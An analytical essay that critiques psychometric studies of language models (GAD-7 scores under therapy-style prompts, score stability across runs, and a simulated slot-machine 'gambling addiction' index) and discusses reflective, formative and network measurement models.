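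| Interview style | What the prompt told the model | Mean GAD-7 total | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | It was a client and could trust the therapist | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy | It was a client and would restate its answers | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | It was a respondent in a structured interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Boundary-setting | It should say so if claiming feelings would mislead | 0 | 0% |

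The neutral sessions scored one point in total. In the boundary-setting group, 24 sessions scored 0, and in one the model declined every item. Khadangi and colleagues rightly excluded that session from the average instead of counting it as a zero. The experiment did not include Claude, so the averages describe only products that had accepted the client role.

The models correctly named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions when asked after the seventh item. Recognising a test is therefore not enough to produce a low score. This result is a little weaker than it looks, because the models may not have recognised the test at the first item.

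It is also unclear how much of the difference came from warmth. The neutral interview removed the client role along with the reassurance, and the boundary-setting prompt all but told the models to deny having symptoms. The cognitive therapy prompt included no promise of safety or trust, yet its scores were slightly higher than those in warm therapy, which suggests that the client role mattered more. However, the cognitive therapist also asked the model to find a "global negative belief" in each of its answers, which could have raised the scores. A cold therapist with an ordinary client would be a better test. Another experiment had roughly this kind of session but did not include the GAD-7 in it.

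The GAD-7 has no reverse-keyed items, so an AI agent that portrays an anxious client would get the same total score as one that tends to agree with the therapist.

### A stable theme or an assigned part

Khadangi and colleagues believe that the models have a stable habit of describing themselves in terms of training, evaluation, constraint and a worth that depends on being useful. Each model has its own version, and the interviewer's manner determines whether the model expresses it as fear and shame or as technical description. They call the distress-like answers "synthetic psychopathology" but do not claim that the models feel anything.

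On another reading, the models play whatever role the prompt sets up. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argued that a chatbot expressing a wish to survive is playing a character, often a human one, and that the wish belongs to the character. People in therapy usually have problems, so a model playing a client supplies some and fills in the questionnaire to match. Gemini's life story seems to contain such material. One of its painful memories was a "100 Billion Dollar Error" about the James Webb telescope, which Google's earlier chatbot Bard had made in 2023. Newspapers reported that mistake widely, so Gemini could have learned the story from its training text.

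The GAD-7 results fit both readings, since both allow the prompt to change the answers. Most of the evidence for a stable habit comes from the other three experiments, which had 425 sessions and no clinical questionnaire. The researchers coded the models' open-ended answers for eleven themes, such as shame, fear of replacement, pressure from evaluation, and limits.

One experiment compared continuous conversations with sessions in which every question began a new chat. The number of themes was nearly the same (a difference of 0.13 standard deviations), so the models did not need a long conversation to express distress. History still had some effect, because themes became more frequent during a continuous conversation and less frequent across the series of new chats. But each new chat repeated the role instructions, so the experiment removed the earlier conversation without removing the role.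 Khadangi and colleagues also point out that the first answers had equally many themes in both conditions, but the conditions were identical until the second question, so this doesn't show whether history matters.

The researchers also restricted the models' language. When they banned terms such as "training" and "developers", the share of answers that explicitly mentioned training fell from 17.1 to 1.1 per cent, while the share containing shame stayed at a little over 40 per cent. When the models had to speak of themselves in the third person, without emotional language, none of the 175 answers contained shame, but 60 per cent still mentioned training. In another test, the therapist gave the model an "authoritative" summary stating that it felt no shame or fear. This did not reduce the themes, though naming them in the summary may have prompted the model to keep mentioning them.

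The best evidence against a simple role-play account comes from a performance review that cast the model as a system under evaluation, with no therapist or client. The themes were at least as common there as in therapy, so a therapy script alone does not explain them. This evidence is limited because the review included questions about recurring fears and an inner sense of pressure. The themes also included training and limits, which a chatbot could hardly avoid when accurately describing how it works.

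Every prompt also told the model to answer as itself, by its product name. The same themes could therefore recur with a therapist, a journalist and a manager because the model was playing a character called Grok each time. Khadangi and colleagues propose giving models other identities in future experiments. If Grok told the same story about itself when asked to speak as an accountant, that would be strong evidence for their reading. The claim that each model has its own version of the habit also needs more support. Gemini expressed more shame and Grok more worry about evaluation, but the similarity between the models' theme profiles was at least 0.947, where 1 means identical proportions.

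Some evidence from models' internal states fits the role-play reading. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how close these states were to those of the models' default assistant persona after different kinds of user messages. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the models near the default. Emotional disclosure by users and pressure on the models to reflect on their own processes moved them away from it. A therapy session applies similar pressure, so a model that takes the GAD-7 afterwards may not answer as the persona most users meet. The experiment did not use clinical questionnaires, so this connection is an inference.

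Khadangi and colleagues count nine of ten results as consistent with their reading. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a habit that can appear as a GAD-7 anxiety score of 14 in one interview and 0 in another is compatible with almost any score. The models do seem to return to a small set of themes when asked about their history, but the assigned role is the simpler explanation for the clinical scores.

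### Stability across repeated runs

In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 questionnaires in Russian, including the GAD-7 and several other anxiety and depression scales. The models saw each questionnaire whole, under a prompt that began by telling them they were human. The researchers chose this prompt because it led to the fewest refusals and the most scorable answers, but it also discouraged models from answering that a question did not apply to them.

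When Fedorinina and colleagues asked for explanations, many models described imagining an emotionally balanced person. One attributed its row of zeros to a lack of information about the person, not to a diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model chose its answers, but the explanations are consistent with the instruction to answer as a human.

Each model completed every questionnaire three times at each of two or three temperature settings. For each scale, Fedorinina and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a model's scores, s, by their mean to get the coefficient of variation:

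CV = s / mean × 100%

Depression and anxiety scales were the least stable by this measure, and the general personality questionnaires were very stable. But the coefficient of variation (CV) rises steeply as the mean approaches zero, even when the standard deviation stays the same. For example, a model that scores 0 in eight runs and 1 in the ninth has a mean of 0.11, a standard deviation of 0.33 and a CV of 300 per cent. If the scores were 50 and 51 instead, the standard deviation would be the same but the CV would be 0.7 per cent.

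For scores that cannot be negative, the highest possible coefficient of variation (CV) is 100 per cent times the square root of the number of runs, which is 300 per cent for nine runs and 245 per cent for six. A model reaches this maximum only if all its scores but one are 0. The largest CVs for GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, with nine runs each, and for GPT-5.5, with six, equal these maximums. Each of these models therefore scored 0 in all but one run on at least one scale.

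The CV would be the same whether the exception was 1 point or 20. Fedorinina and colleagues note that some of the large CVs come from scales with higher means, such as the Beck Depression Inventory, so low means may not explain the whole result. Dividing each standard deviation by its scale's range would allow a fairer comparison of clinical and personality scores. The experiment also varied only the temperature, and even a perfectly stable score might change under another prompt, as the GAD-7 totals did in the therapy study.

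Scales for the same condition agreed only moderately. Across the models, the anxiety scales correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.76, and response bias could account for some of this correlation. The depression scales correlated at 0.34 to 0.63, with only one correlation statistically significant.

Fedorinina and colleagues also asked 15 people to complete the questionnaires and to have their usual chatbots complete them too. Across 40 scales, people's scores correlated at 0.63 with their chatbots' scores. This could happen even if the chatbots had not adapted to their users, because two unrelated sets of scores will correlate if nearly everyone scores high on some scales and low on others. The correlation was not significant for the anxiety and depression questionnaires considered separately.

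### The comparison with human symptoms

Fedorinina and colleagues see a parallel with people, whose symptoms also change more than their personalities. They cite *Is personality stable and symptoms fleeting?* (2022), which assessed 550 adolescent girls every nine months for three years. The girls' ranking on personality traits was generally more stable than their ranking on symptoms, but the differences were "modest and variable". Their ranking on symptoms was also highly stable, so girls who had more symptoms than the others at the start still tended to have more three years later.

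A girl's symptoms may change because something has happened to her since the last assessment, whereas a model's scores differ between runs of the same prompt mainly because it draws its words at random. Rank-order stability also measures whether respondents keep their places relative to one another, while the coefficient of variation measures how widely one respondent's scores spread. A closer parallel would be to rank the 22 models on each scale in every run and check whether their order changes more for depression than for personality.

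## Turning gambling disorder into a score for betting behaviour

A language model can bet, at least with imaginary money, though it can't lose sleep. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a simulated slot machine and scored their bets for signs of gambling disorder.

They posted the first version in September 2025 and a heavily revised one, for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in November 2026. In the first, they combined three indicators into a single Irrationality Index and concluded that "AI systems have developed human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". In the second, they reported the indicators separately, measured loss chasing differently and used "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour.

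### The slot machine

The agent starts with $100 and decides in each round whether to bet or stop. It wins 30 per cent of the time, and a win pays three times the stake, so a $10 bet gains $20 or loses $10. On average, the agent loses ten cents per dollar bet (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.10), whatever the size of the bet. The best strategy for keeping money is therefore to stop before the first round.

In the 2026 version, every bet was fixed at $10 in half of the games. In the other half, the agent could bet anything from $5 to its whole balance. The prompt could also include any combination of five extra sentences. One told the agent to set itself a target, another told it to maximise its reward, a third suggested a hidden pattern, and the last two stated the payout and the win rate. Each model played 50 games for each of the 32 combinations under each betting rule, or 3,200 games in total.

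| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, variable bets | Mean rounds, fixed | Mean rounds, variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Much of the large difference between the two betting rules follows from arithmetic. Losing $100 in $10 bets takes at least ten rounds, and the chance of losing ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. With fixed bets, every model stopped, on average, before the tenth round, so bankruptcy was unlikely whatever the model's tendency to gamble.

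Every bet in this game has the same expected loss, 10 per cent of the stake, so a high bankruptcy rate doesn't mean that a model picked especially bad bets. With variable betting, LLaMA staked an average of $570 per game and lost about $60, close to the expected 10 per cent. It lost more than the other models because it staked more in total.

### Scoring one game by hand

Let r be the share of its current balance that an agent bets in a round. The 2025 index used three indicators:

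- Betting aggressiveness (BA) is the average of r over all bets.
- Loss chasing (LC) is the share of losses after which the next bet was larger, counting only losses that the agent followed with another bet.
- Extreme betting (EC) is the share of bets for which r was at least 0.5.

Lee and colleagues combined them with fixed weights:

Irrationality Index = 0.4 × BA + 0.3 × LC + 0.3 × EC

Suppose an agent bets $10, $20, $35 and $35 and loses every time.

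| Round | Balance before the bet | Bet | r | Half the balance or more? | Larger than the last bet? | Rise in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 0.10 | No | – | – |
| 2 | $90 | $20 | 0.22 | No | Yes | 122% |
| 3 | $70 | $35 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes | 125% |
| 4 | $35 | $35 | 1.00 | Yes | No | 100% |

The average of r is 0.456. Two of the three bets that followed a loss were larger than the previous bet, so loss chasing is 0.667. Two of the four bets were extreme, so extreme betting is 0.5. The index is 0.4 × 0.456 + 0.3 × 0.667 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.53.

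The 2026 measure of loss chasing is the average proportional rise in r from a losing bet to the next bet. For this game, it is the average of 1.22, 1.25 and 1.00, or about 1.16. The agent bet $35 again in the last round, which is not chasing under the 2025 measure. Under the 2026 measure it is a doubling, because $35 was half of the balance the first time and all of it the second.

A person who has lost half of their money and still bets the same amount is risking a larger share of what remains. But clinicians ask about chasing to learn whether the person is trying to win money back, and an unchanged bet is poor evidence of that.

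### Chasing without a choice

The 2026 measure registers loss chasing even when the stake is fixed and the agent decides only whether to keep playing. If the agent starts with $100 and loses a $10 bet, its balance falls to $90, so r, the next bet as a share of the balance, rises from 10 to 11.1 per cent, an increase of 11 per cent. If the agent loses ten times in a row, r rises by more each time, and loss chasing averages 31 per cent over the game.

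This drift appears in LLaMA's fixed-bet games, where r tended to increase as the game went on, with an average rank correlation of 0.114 between r and the round number. The correlation was much higher under variable betting (0.443), so LLaMA's choices also contributed to the increase. Comparing variable with fixed betting, as Lee and colleagues usually do, removes only part of the drift, because the drift depends on how far the balance has fallen, and the balance falls further in the variable games.

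The new measure also makes the most surprising difference between the two versions harder to interpret. In 2025, the models seemed to chase wins more than losses, but in 2026 the larger rise came after losses. Measuring the rise relative to the balance makes that result more likely, because the balance shrinks after a loss and grows after a win. If an agent wins its first $10 bet, its balance goes up to $120, and another $10 bet reduces r by 17 per cent. An agent that never changes its stake therefore appears to bet more boldly after losses and more cautiously after wins.

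The models also changed between versions. The 2025 results came from four commercial models, and the 2026 version added LLaMA and Gemma to the behavioural comparison. According to the later version, even the commercial models differ, with some raising their bets after wins and others continuing to play whatever happens. The two versions therefore cannot show whether language models as a group chase losses or wins. This matters for the clinical label because the diagnostic criterion for chasing is about losses, and no criterion covers raising bets after a win.

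### Bankruptcy as part of the score

In 2025, Lee and colleagues found correlations of .77 to .93 between the Irrationality Index and bankruptcy. These correlations are weak evidence for the index because an agent cannot go bankrupt without scoring on it. An agent can reach zero only by betting its entire balance and losing, so every bankrupt game includes at least one bet with an r of 1, which increases both betting aggressiveness and extreme betting.

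This is criterion contamination, because the index counts the bet that causes the bankruptcy. Svetieva and Walker found the same fault in the PGSI's correlations with the SOGS and DSM-IV, where the questionnaires shared questions.

The overlap is greatest in short games. An agent that bets all $100 in the first round and loses has a betting aggressiveness of 1 and an extreme betting score of 1, and it has no later round in which to chase the loss. If loss chasing is counted as 0, the agent's index is 0.7, higher than in the four-round game above. In the 2026 data, 320 of Gemini's 769 bankruptcies under variable betting came from a single large first bet.

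The betting rules can also link the index to bankruptcy. Fixed $10 bets keep r low at first and make bankruptcy unlikely, while variable betting allows both a high r and bankruptcy. If a researcher pools games of both kinds, the index and the bankruptcy rate will rise together even if the agents choose their stakes at random.

Some of the correlation may still reflect a real tendency, because an agent can make extreme bets and win. To find out how much, a researcher could calculate the index from the first few rounds and use it to predict which surviving agents later go bankrupt.

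### Clinical signs with no counterpart in the game

Lee and colleagues base their indicators on clinical descriptions of gambling. DSM-5 lists nine criteria for gambling disorder, and a diagnosis requires four of them. The table compares the main signs in DSM-5, the PGSI and the SOGS with what the slot machine game can record.

| Clinical sign | Where it appears | Nearest measure in the game |
|---|---|---|
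| Returning another day to win back losses | DSM-5, PGSI, SOGS | Loss chasing, within one game |
| Betting more than one can afford | PGSI | Betting aggressiveness, extreme betting |
| Needing larger bets for the same excitement | DSM-5, PGSI | Rising bets, without the excitement |
| Gambling more than intended | SOGS | Raising a target during play |
| Failing to stop or cut down | DSM-5, SOGS | Continuing to play |
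| Borrowing, or relying on others for money | DSM-5, PGSI, SOGS | None |
| Lying about gambling or hiding it | DSM-5, SOGS | None |
| Guilt about gambling | PGSI, SOGS | None |
| Harm to health, finances, work or relationships | DSM-5, PGSI, SOGS, in different forms | None |
| Preoccupation, restlessness, gambling when distressed | DSM-5 | None |

Even the closest matches between the clinical criteria and the betting behaviour are loose. Clinically, chasing losses means returning to gamble on another day, which the game doesn't allow for. An agent that bets again after a loss is doing what almost everyone does after one losing spin at a slot machine.

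"Affording" a bet also means little in the game. Betting half of their savings is serious for a person because they need the money for rent. The agent can't use its $100 for anything outside the game, and the agent starts the next game with another $100.

With a generous reading of the table, an agent could meet three DSM-5 criteria (chasing losses, needing larger bets and failing to stop), one fewer than a diagnosis requires. On the SOGS, it could score at most 3 points (chasing, gambling more than intended and being unable to stop), below the cut-off of 5. PGSI scores, however, depend on how often each problem occurred. An agent could get up to 9 points on the questions about chasing, larger bets and affordability, and 8 are enough for the problem gambler category. The same betting could therefore make an agent a problem gambler on the PGSI but not on the other two instruments.

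No published experiment appears to have had a model answer a complete gambling screen about itself and then compared its score with its bets. Meyer and colleagues used a complete screen, but only with a real person's answers in the prompt.

Human research measures the severity of a person's gambling problem separately from their behaviour in a betting task. In *Hazardous gambling behavior is associated with amplified emotional reactivity to gambling outcomes*, Cholewick and Bennett (2025) had 100 people play a simulated slot machine, then related the severity of each person's hazardous gambling to their choices and emotional reactions in the task. People with more hazardous gambling reacted more strongly to the outcomes. The Irrationality Index has no separate measure of severity, so it treats the same bets as both the behaviour and the evidence that the behaviour is disordered.

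### Reading disorder into a model's explanations

Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of disordered thinking in what the models wrote. Such signs could in principle fill some of the gaps in the table, but many of the examples have simpler explanations.

In one 2025 example, GPT-4o-mini called a $20 bet a "strategic choice". The researchers interpreted this as rationalisation, which they link to the distorted thinking of gambling addicts. But the base prompt printed in the same version of the paper included an instruction to make "rational and strategic" decisions, so the model may just have been repeating it.

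In 2026, they counted keywords instead. Words about recovering losses became more common under variable betting in five of the six models, and in all six when the prompt asked for a target. But the keyword "recover" is a poor guide to intentions, because a keyword count can include advice against chasing losses as a sign of chasing. In one example of the belief that "losses must be recouped", GPT-4.1-mini wrote that it might be tempted to raise its bet to recover losses faster, but then warned that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds if losses continue".

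Lee and colleagues built a second list of thirty expressions from concepts in research on gambling beliefs, and removed the four that the target-setting prompt could have supplied. The prompt still increased the share of games containing the remaining expressions, by 3.1 to 41.9 percentage points depending on the model, so direct copying from the prompt can't explain the increase. But the list includes phrases like "my strategy" and "a good decision", which a chatbot could use in a report about almost anything. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that no human readers checked the rules.

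A model's risk ratings can also conflict with its bets. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person and rate the risk from 0 to 100 in every round. When playing as a poor person, it tended to bet less in rounds it rated as riskier (a rank correlation of −0.41). A shrinking balance could explain both the higher ratings and the smaller bets, because it makes each bet riskier and limits its size. Still, a researcher would rank the rounds very differently by risk rating than by bet size.

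The assigned role had a much larger effect. The poor persona played 37.4 rounds on average and the rich one 1.1. Dubedy considers this difference too large and specific to come from the prompt alone. But the prompt told the rich persona to "avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to "take calculated risks", so a model that followed these instructions would produce a large difference.

Chasing losses can be the right strategy, as it is on one of Dubedy's machines. The machine pays double the stake, and the chance of winning starts at 40 per cent and rises by five percentage points after each loss. After three losses, the chance is 55 per cent, so a $10 bet gains $1 on average. An agent that worked this out would bet more after a run of losses, and a loss-chasing score would count that against it. The slot machine game of Lee and colleagues has no such pattern, but half of the prompts suggest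 that there may be one.

### The freedom to choose a stake

The 2026 version includes experiments designed to find out what causes the behaviour. Because $10 bets can hardly lead to bankruptcy, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same maximum bet in both conditions. With a $70 maximum, for example, one group of agents had to bet $70 every round, and the other could bet any amount up to $70.

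GPT-4o-mini still went bankrupt more often when it could choose, by 11 to 18 percentage points at maximums of $30, $50 and $70. Three commercial models also played with all five extra sentences in the prompt. All three went bankrupt more often with free choice at each of four maximums, and ten of the twelve differences were too large to be likely by chance.

With the base prompt, however, the two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule. Gemini went bankrupt more often with free choice at two of the maximums and less often at the other two. For these models, then, the freedom to choose a stake led to more bankruptcies mainly when the prompt also encouraged play.

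Larger bets do not explain why free choice of stake led to more bankruptcies. Under the full prompt with a $70 maximum, Gemini bet $64.50 on average when the stake was fixed and $47.90 when it could choose. It went bankrupt in 20 per cent of the fixed-stake games and 62 per cent of the free-choice games, which lasted twice as long (5.9 rounds compared with 2.9). Free choice also led to more bankruptcies when the researchers compared games up to the same total amount staked. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with matched maximum bets, because the researchers picked the totals after seeing the runs and had at most 50 games per group in each comparison.

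A further experiment with LLaMA separated the freedoms that variable betting combines.

| Betting rule | Games | Bankrupt | Mean bet | Bet again after first loss | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 100 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 200 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks each stake, up to $70 | 100 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
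| Model picks each stake, up to $100 | 100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

The bankruptcy rate jumped when LLaMA could change its bet after every round. Letting it choose a stake only once or raising the maximum bet made little difference. Lee and colleagues conclude that the bankruptcies come from betting again after a loss rather than from large stakes.

The study's clearest causal result is that LLaMA persists when it can adjust its stakes, but the experiment doesn't establish why. Under the fixed rule, an agent that loses $70 has $30 left and must bet all of it to continue, while an agent that can revise its stake can continue with a smaller bet. LLaMA may have kept playing because it could reduce its bets, which is close to the opposite of the escalation that the loss-chasing indicator is meant to detect.

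It also suggests that the 2025 index emphasised the wrong behaviour. Two of its three indicators, which carry 70 per cent of the weight, reflect how much of its balance an agent bets, and none directly measures how long the agent keeps playing.

### Targets that make large bets sensible

Asking for a target was among the strongest influences on the models. In 2025, the prompt supplied the target of doubling the initial $100 to $200. When every bet loses money on average, large bets are the best way to reach a target because they take fewer rounds, and each extra round adds to the expected loss.

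Suppose an agent always bets just enough to reach $200 with one win, or everything it has if one win cannot get it there. It bets $50 first and, if it loses, the remaining $50. This strategy reaches $200 about 45 per cent of the time, while betting $10 a round until the money doubles or runs out succeeds only about 25 per cent of the time. Yet an agent that follows the better strategy and loses both bets scores 0.6 on the Irrationality Index, which penalises it for pursuing its assigned goal well.

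In 2026, Lee and colleagues had the models choose their own targets and also tested the effect in a second game, where the agent could leave with its money or choose one of three risky investments. All three investments lost 10 per cent on average and differed only in how much their results varied. The instruction to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate by 24.5 percentage points in the four commercial models, but by only 2 points in LLaMA and Gemma, an increase that could be due to chance.

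Many models also changed their targets. By a strict count, the commercial models raised their target during play in 37 per cent of games when the prompt asked them only to set one, in 29 per cent when it also told them to maximise their reward, and in almost none when it did not mention a target. Part of this difference is built in, because an agent without a target has nothing to raise. A better test counted only targets that a model raised after reaching them, and the difference between prompts remained in all four commercial models. This is harder to explain as sensible play, because an agent that reaches its $200 target and then aims for $400 is giving up the one good reason it had for betting.

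The same game shows how easily a scoring rule can make an agent look risky. Many GPT replies reached their length limit before stating a decision, and the software recorded the last option mentioned. The commercial models' menu listed options from safest to riskiest, so a reply cut off while discussing them in order would often count as a risky choice. When they had no target, GPT-4o-mini appeared to choose the riskiest option 45 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 36 per cent. In replies that included a decision, the figure for the two models together was about 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues report this problem and say that only the direction of the GPT results is reliable.

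### Knowing the odds

An agent that does not know the odds may be ignorant rather than reckless, so two of the five extra sentences gave the payout and the win rate, which are enough to calculate the average loss of ten cents per dollar bet. The models still went bankrupt, and in the four that Lee and colleagues analysed for this comparison, the bankruptcy rate under variable betting was higher when the prompt contained both sentences than when it did not.

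Prompts that gave the odds were also longer on average, and longer prompts went with more bankruptcies. When the researchers compared prompts with the same number of extra sentences, the result reversed, and the bankruptcy rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower with the odds than without them.

This comparison is also unfair. When a prompt's two extra sentences are both about the odds, it has no instruction to set a target or maximise rewards. Seven of the other nine possible pairs include at least one of those instructions, which were the most likely to increase risk-taking, so their absence may explain the lower bankruptcy rate. The experiment does show that giving these models the necessary figures is not enough to stop them from betting.

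In another experiment, with a maximum bet of $70, some prompts stated outright that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately is the best choice. These prompts worked much better.

| Model | Bankrupt with free choice, no explanation | Bankrupt with free choice, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 2% |
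| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 82% | 47% |

Explaining in the prompt that stopping was best nearly eliminated the problem for Gemini and Gemma. That fits a failure to draw the right conclusion from the odds, or uncertainty about what the user wants, better than it fits a disorder whose criteria include repeated failure to stop. LLaMA, however, still went bankrupt in almost half of its games after the same explanation. Its persistence could still come from difficulty following instructions, as it is one of the two smallest models in the study.

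### Older models and different prompts

All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and each was a small or inexpensive member of its family, so the results cannot be read as rates for the agents that companies use in late 2026. Newer models may not bet more sensibly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Asking the models to decide rationally reduced their biases, as it did with the slot machine.

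The experimental setting can affect the bankruptcy rate as much as the model does. LLaMA 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 211 of the 6,400 games that Lee and colleagues analysed in 2025, or 3.3 per cent. In the 2026 slot machine experiment, it went bankrupt in 36 per cent of 3,200 games. The earlier experiment's printed base prompt gave the odds and asked for rational decisions, while the later one did neither and placed the model in a casino. Nobody has tested which of these changes, or what other difference between the experiments, raised the rate more than tenfold.

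## Whether the parts of a composite index belong together

The 2025 Irrationality Index adds betting aggressiveness, loss chasing and extreme betting into one number. To justify adding them, a researcher must explain how these indicators relate to irrationality. Psychometricians use three main accounts of how indicators relate to an attribute, and each makes different predictions about the same data.

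### Reflective, formative and network models

In a reflective model, one attribute causes all the indicators, and the equation is the one given earlier for a single questionnaire item. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of mathematical skill, which causes a person's answer to "Does two plus two equal four?" If gambling severity worked this way, an agent with more severe gambling would tend to score higher on all three indicators. The indicators would correlate across agents, but not among agents with exactly the same severity. Leaving out one indicator would make the total less precise without changing what it measured.

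In a formative model, the arrows run from the indicators to the total. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, separates two versions:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

In the upper equation, the indicators x cause an attribute η (eta) with strengths γ, and ζ (zeta) stands for causes that the researcher has left out. For example, losing a job, a medical bill and a rent increase can each put a household under financial strain. They need not occur together, and a measure that left out medical bills would cover a narrower kind of strain. In the lower equation, the indicators are added together with weights w to form a composite c. The Irrationality Index is a composite by construction.

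In a network model, the indicators affect one another directly. For instance, insomnia causes fatigue, which makes it hard to concentrate. Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in a commentary on Borsboom's *A network theory of mental disorders*, explain that on this view the symptoms are parts of a disorder rather than effects of it. Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues (2011), in *The Small World of Psychopathology*, built such a network from the overlap between symptoms in DSM-IV. Half of the symptoms were connected, and the distance between two disorders in the network predicted how often patients had both.

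Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, describe a network with the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Leaving out a constant that does not matter here, the probability of a pattern of symptoms is:

P(x) = exp(Σ τⱼxⱼ + Σ ωⱼₖxⱼxₖ) / Z

Each x is 1 if the symptom is present and 0 if absent. τ (tau) is the symptom's own tendency to appear, ω (omega) is the strength of the link between two symptoms, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second sum runs over all pairs of symptoms.

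Suppose the symptoms are chasing losses, borrowing and hiding the gambling, with τ = −2 for each symptom and a link of ω = 2 between each pair. The links raise the rate of each symptom from 12 to 50 per cent, and people tend to have all three (36 per cent) or none (36 per cent). If a clinician could make borrowing impossible, the rate of each remaining symptom would fall from 50 to 19 per cent. In a reflective model, blocking one symptom would leave the others unchanged.

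A single questionnaire can mix causes and effects of the condition it measures. *Extending basic principles of measurement models to the design and validation* describes Bollen and Lennox's example of a widely used depression scale. Feeling sad looks like an effect of depression, but feeling unattractive may be both an effect and a cause.

### When alpha is evidence

A reflective model predicts that indicators will correlate, and Cronbach's alpha rises when they do. A low alpha is therefore evidence against the model, and a high alpha is some evidence for it. A formative model doesn't predict that indicators will correlate, so Kruasom rejects internal consistency as a criterion of validity for formative indicators. For example, dropping medical bills from the strain measure because they correlate poorly with job loss would raise alpha but make the measure worse.

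Network and reflective models both predict correlations between indicators, so alpha doesn't distinguish them. In the gambling example, any two symptoms correlate at 0.61 and alpha is 0.83, although nothing causes all three. Factor analysis has the same weakness. Kruasom notes that direct links between indicators can produce much the same correlations as a common factor, so the single factor in the PGSI data is also compatible with a network.

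Even when a composite index is read as reflective, a high alpha is not enough to show that its parts belong together, because alpha also rises with the number of items. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats a calculation by Cortina in which eighteen items on three unrelated dimensions reach an alpha of 0.64.

Alpha can also be used without assuming a common cause. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defend it as a lower bound on reliability, the degree to which a total would come out the same on repetition. This use requires that the errors in different items be unrelated. The betting indicators do not meet this condition because aggressiveness and extreme betting are calculated from the same bets. An agent with an extreme betting score of 0.4 must have an aggressiveness score between 0.2 and 0.7, because two fifths of its bets were at least half its balance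 and the rest were less than half. The two scores would therefore tend to correlate in almost any set of agents, even agents that bet at random.

Psychometricians also disagree about whether to add up items. McNeish and Wolf argued for scores from a fitted statistical model over simple totals, and Widaman and Revelle (2022) defended totals in their reply, *Thinking thrice about sum scores*. Sijtsma and colleagues added a mathematical argument that people with higher totals on a set of yes-or-no items have more of the underlying attribute on average, provided that one attribute drives all the items, the items are unrelated once that attribute is held fixed, and a yes never becomes less likely as the attribute increases. In their simulations, the plain total often tracked the true attribute better than an estimate from a fitted model did.

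*Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* reports McNeish's worry that this defence could "unintentionally preserve psychometric illiteracy". The worry is reasonable, because the result helps only researchers who have checked its conditions. The Irrationality Index does not meet those conditions, because its indicators are proportions and two of them share their data.

A total score can also be useful when its items have no common cause. Edelsbrunner (2022), in *A model and its fit lie in the eye of the beholder*, defends such totals as formative measures. Sijtsma and colleagues suggest that a network's total score can summarise its overall state, much as a stock market index summarises share prices. Both defences could apply to a betting index, but neither would make it a measure of underlying severity.

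### How weights change a ranking

In a composite, somebody has to choose the weights. The choice can decide which of two hypothetical agents looks worse.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Betting aggressiveness | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Loss chasing | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Extreme betting | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Index with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.35 | **0.36** |
| Index with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | **0.40** | 0.34 |

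If the other two indicators share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the weight on aggressiveness passes 0.43, just above the 0.4 used in the 2025 index.

Under a reflective model, there is a best set of weights, which depends on how strongly and cleanly each indicator reflects the attribute. The choice of weights also matters less, because indicators with a strong common cause usually rank agents in the same order. In a composite, the weights are part of the definition, so changing them changes what the composite means, as Kruasom points out. The two indices in the table are therefore different measures, and a developer has to choose between them by purpose. A bank that fears one ruinous trade has reason to put more weight on extreme bets than a researcher who studies reactions to losses would.

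The problem also arises with real models. Lee and colleagues report average indicator values for Gemma and LLaMA, the two downloadable models in the gambling study. The table below applies the 2025 weights to the slot machine averages but uses the 2026 definition of loss chasing.

| Slot machine, all games | Gemma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Betting aggressiveness | 0.173 | 0.225 |
| Loss chasing | 0.307 | 0.166 |
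| Extreme betting | 0.029 | 0.135 |
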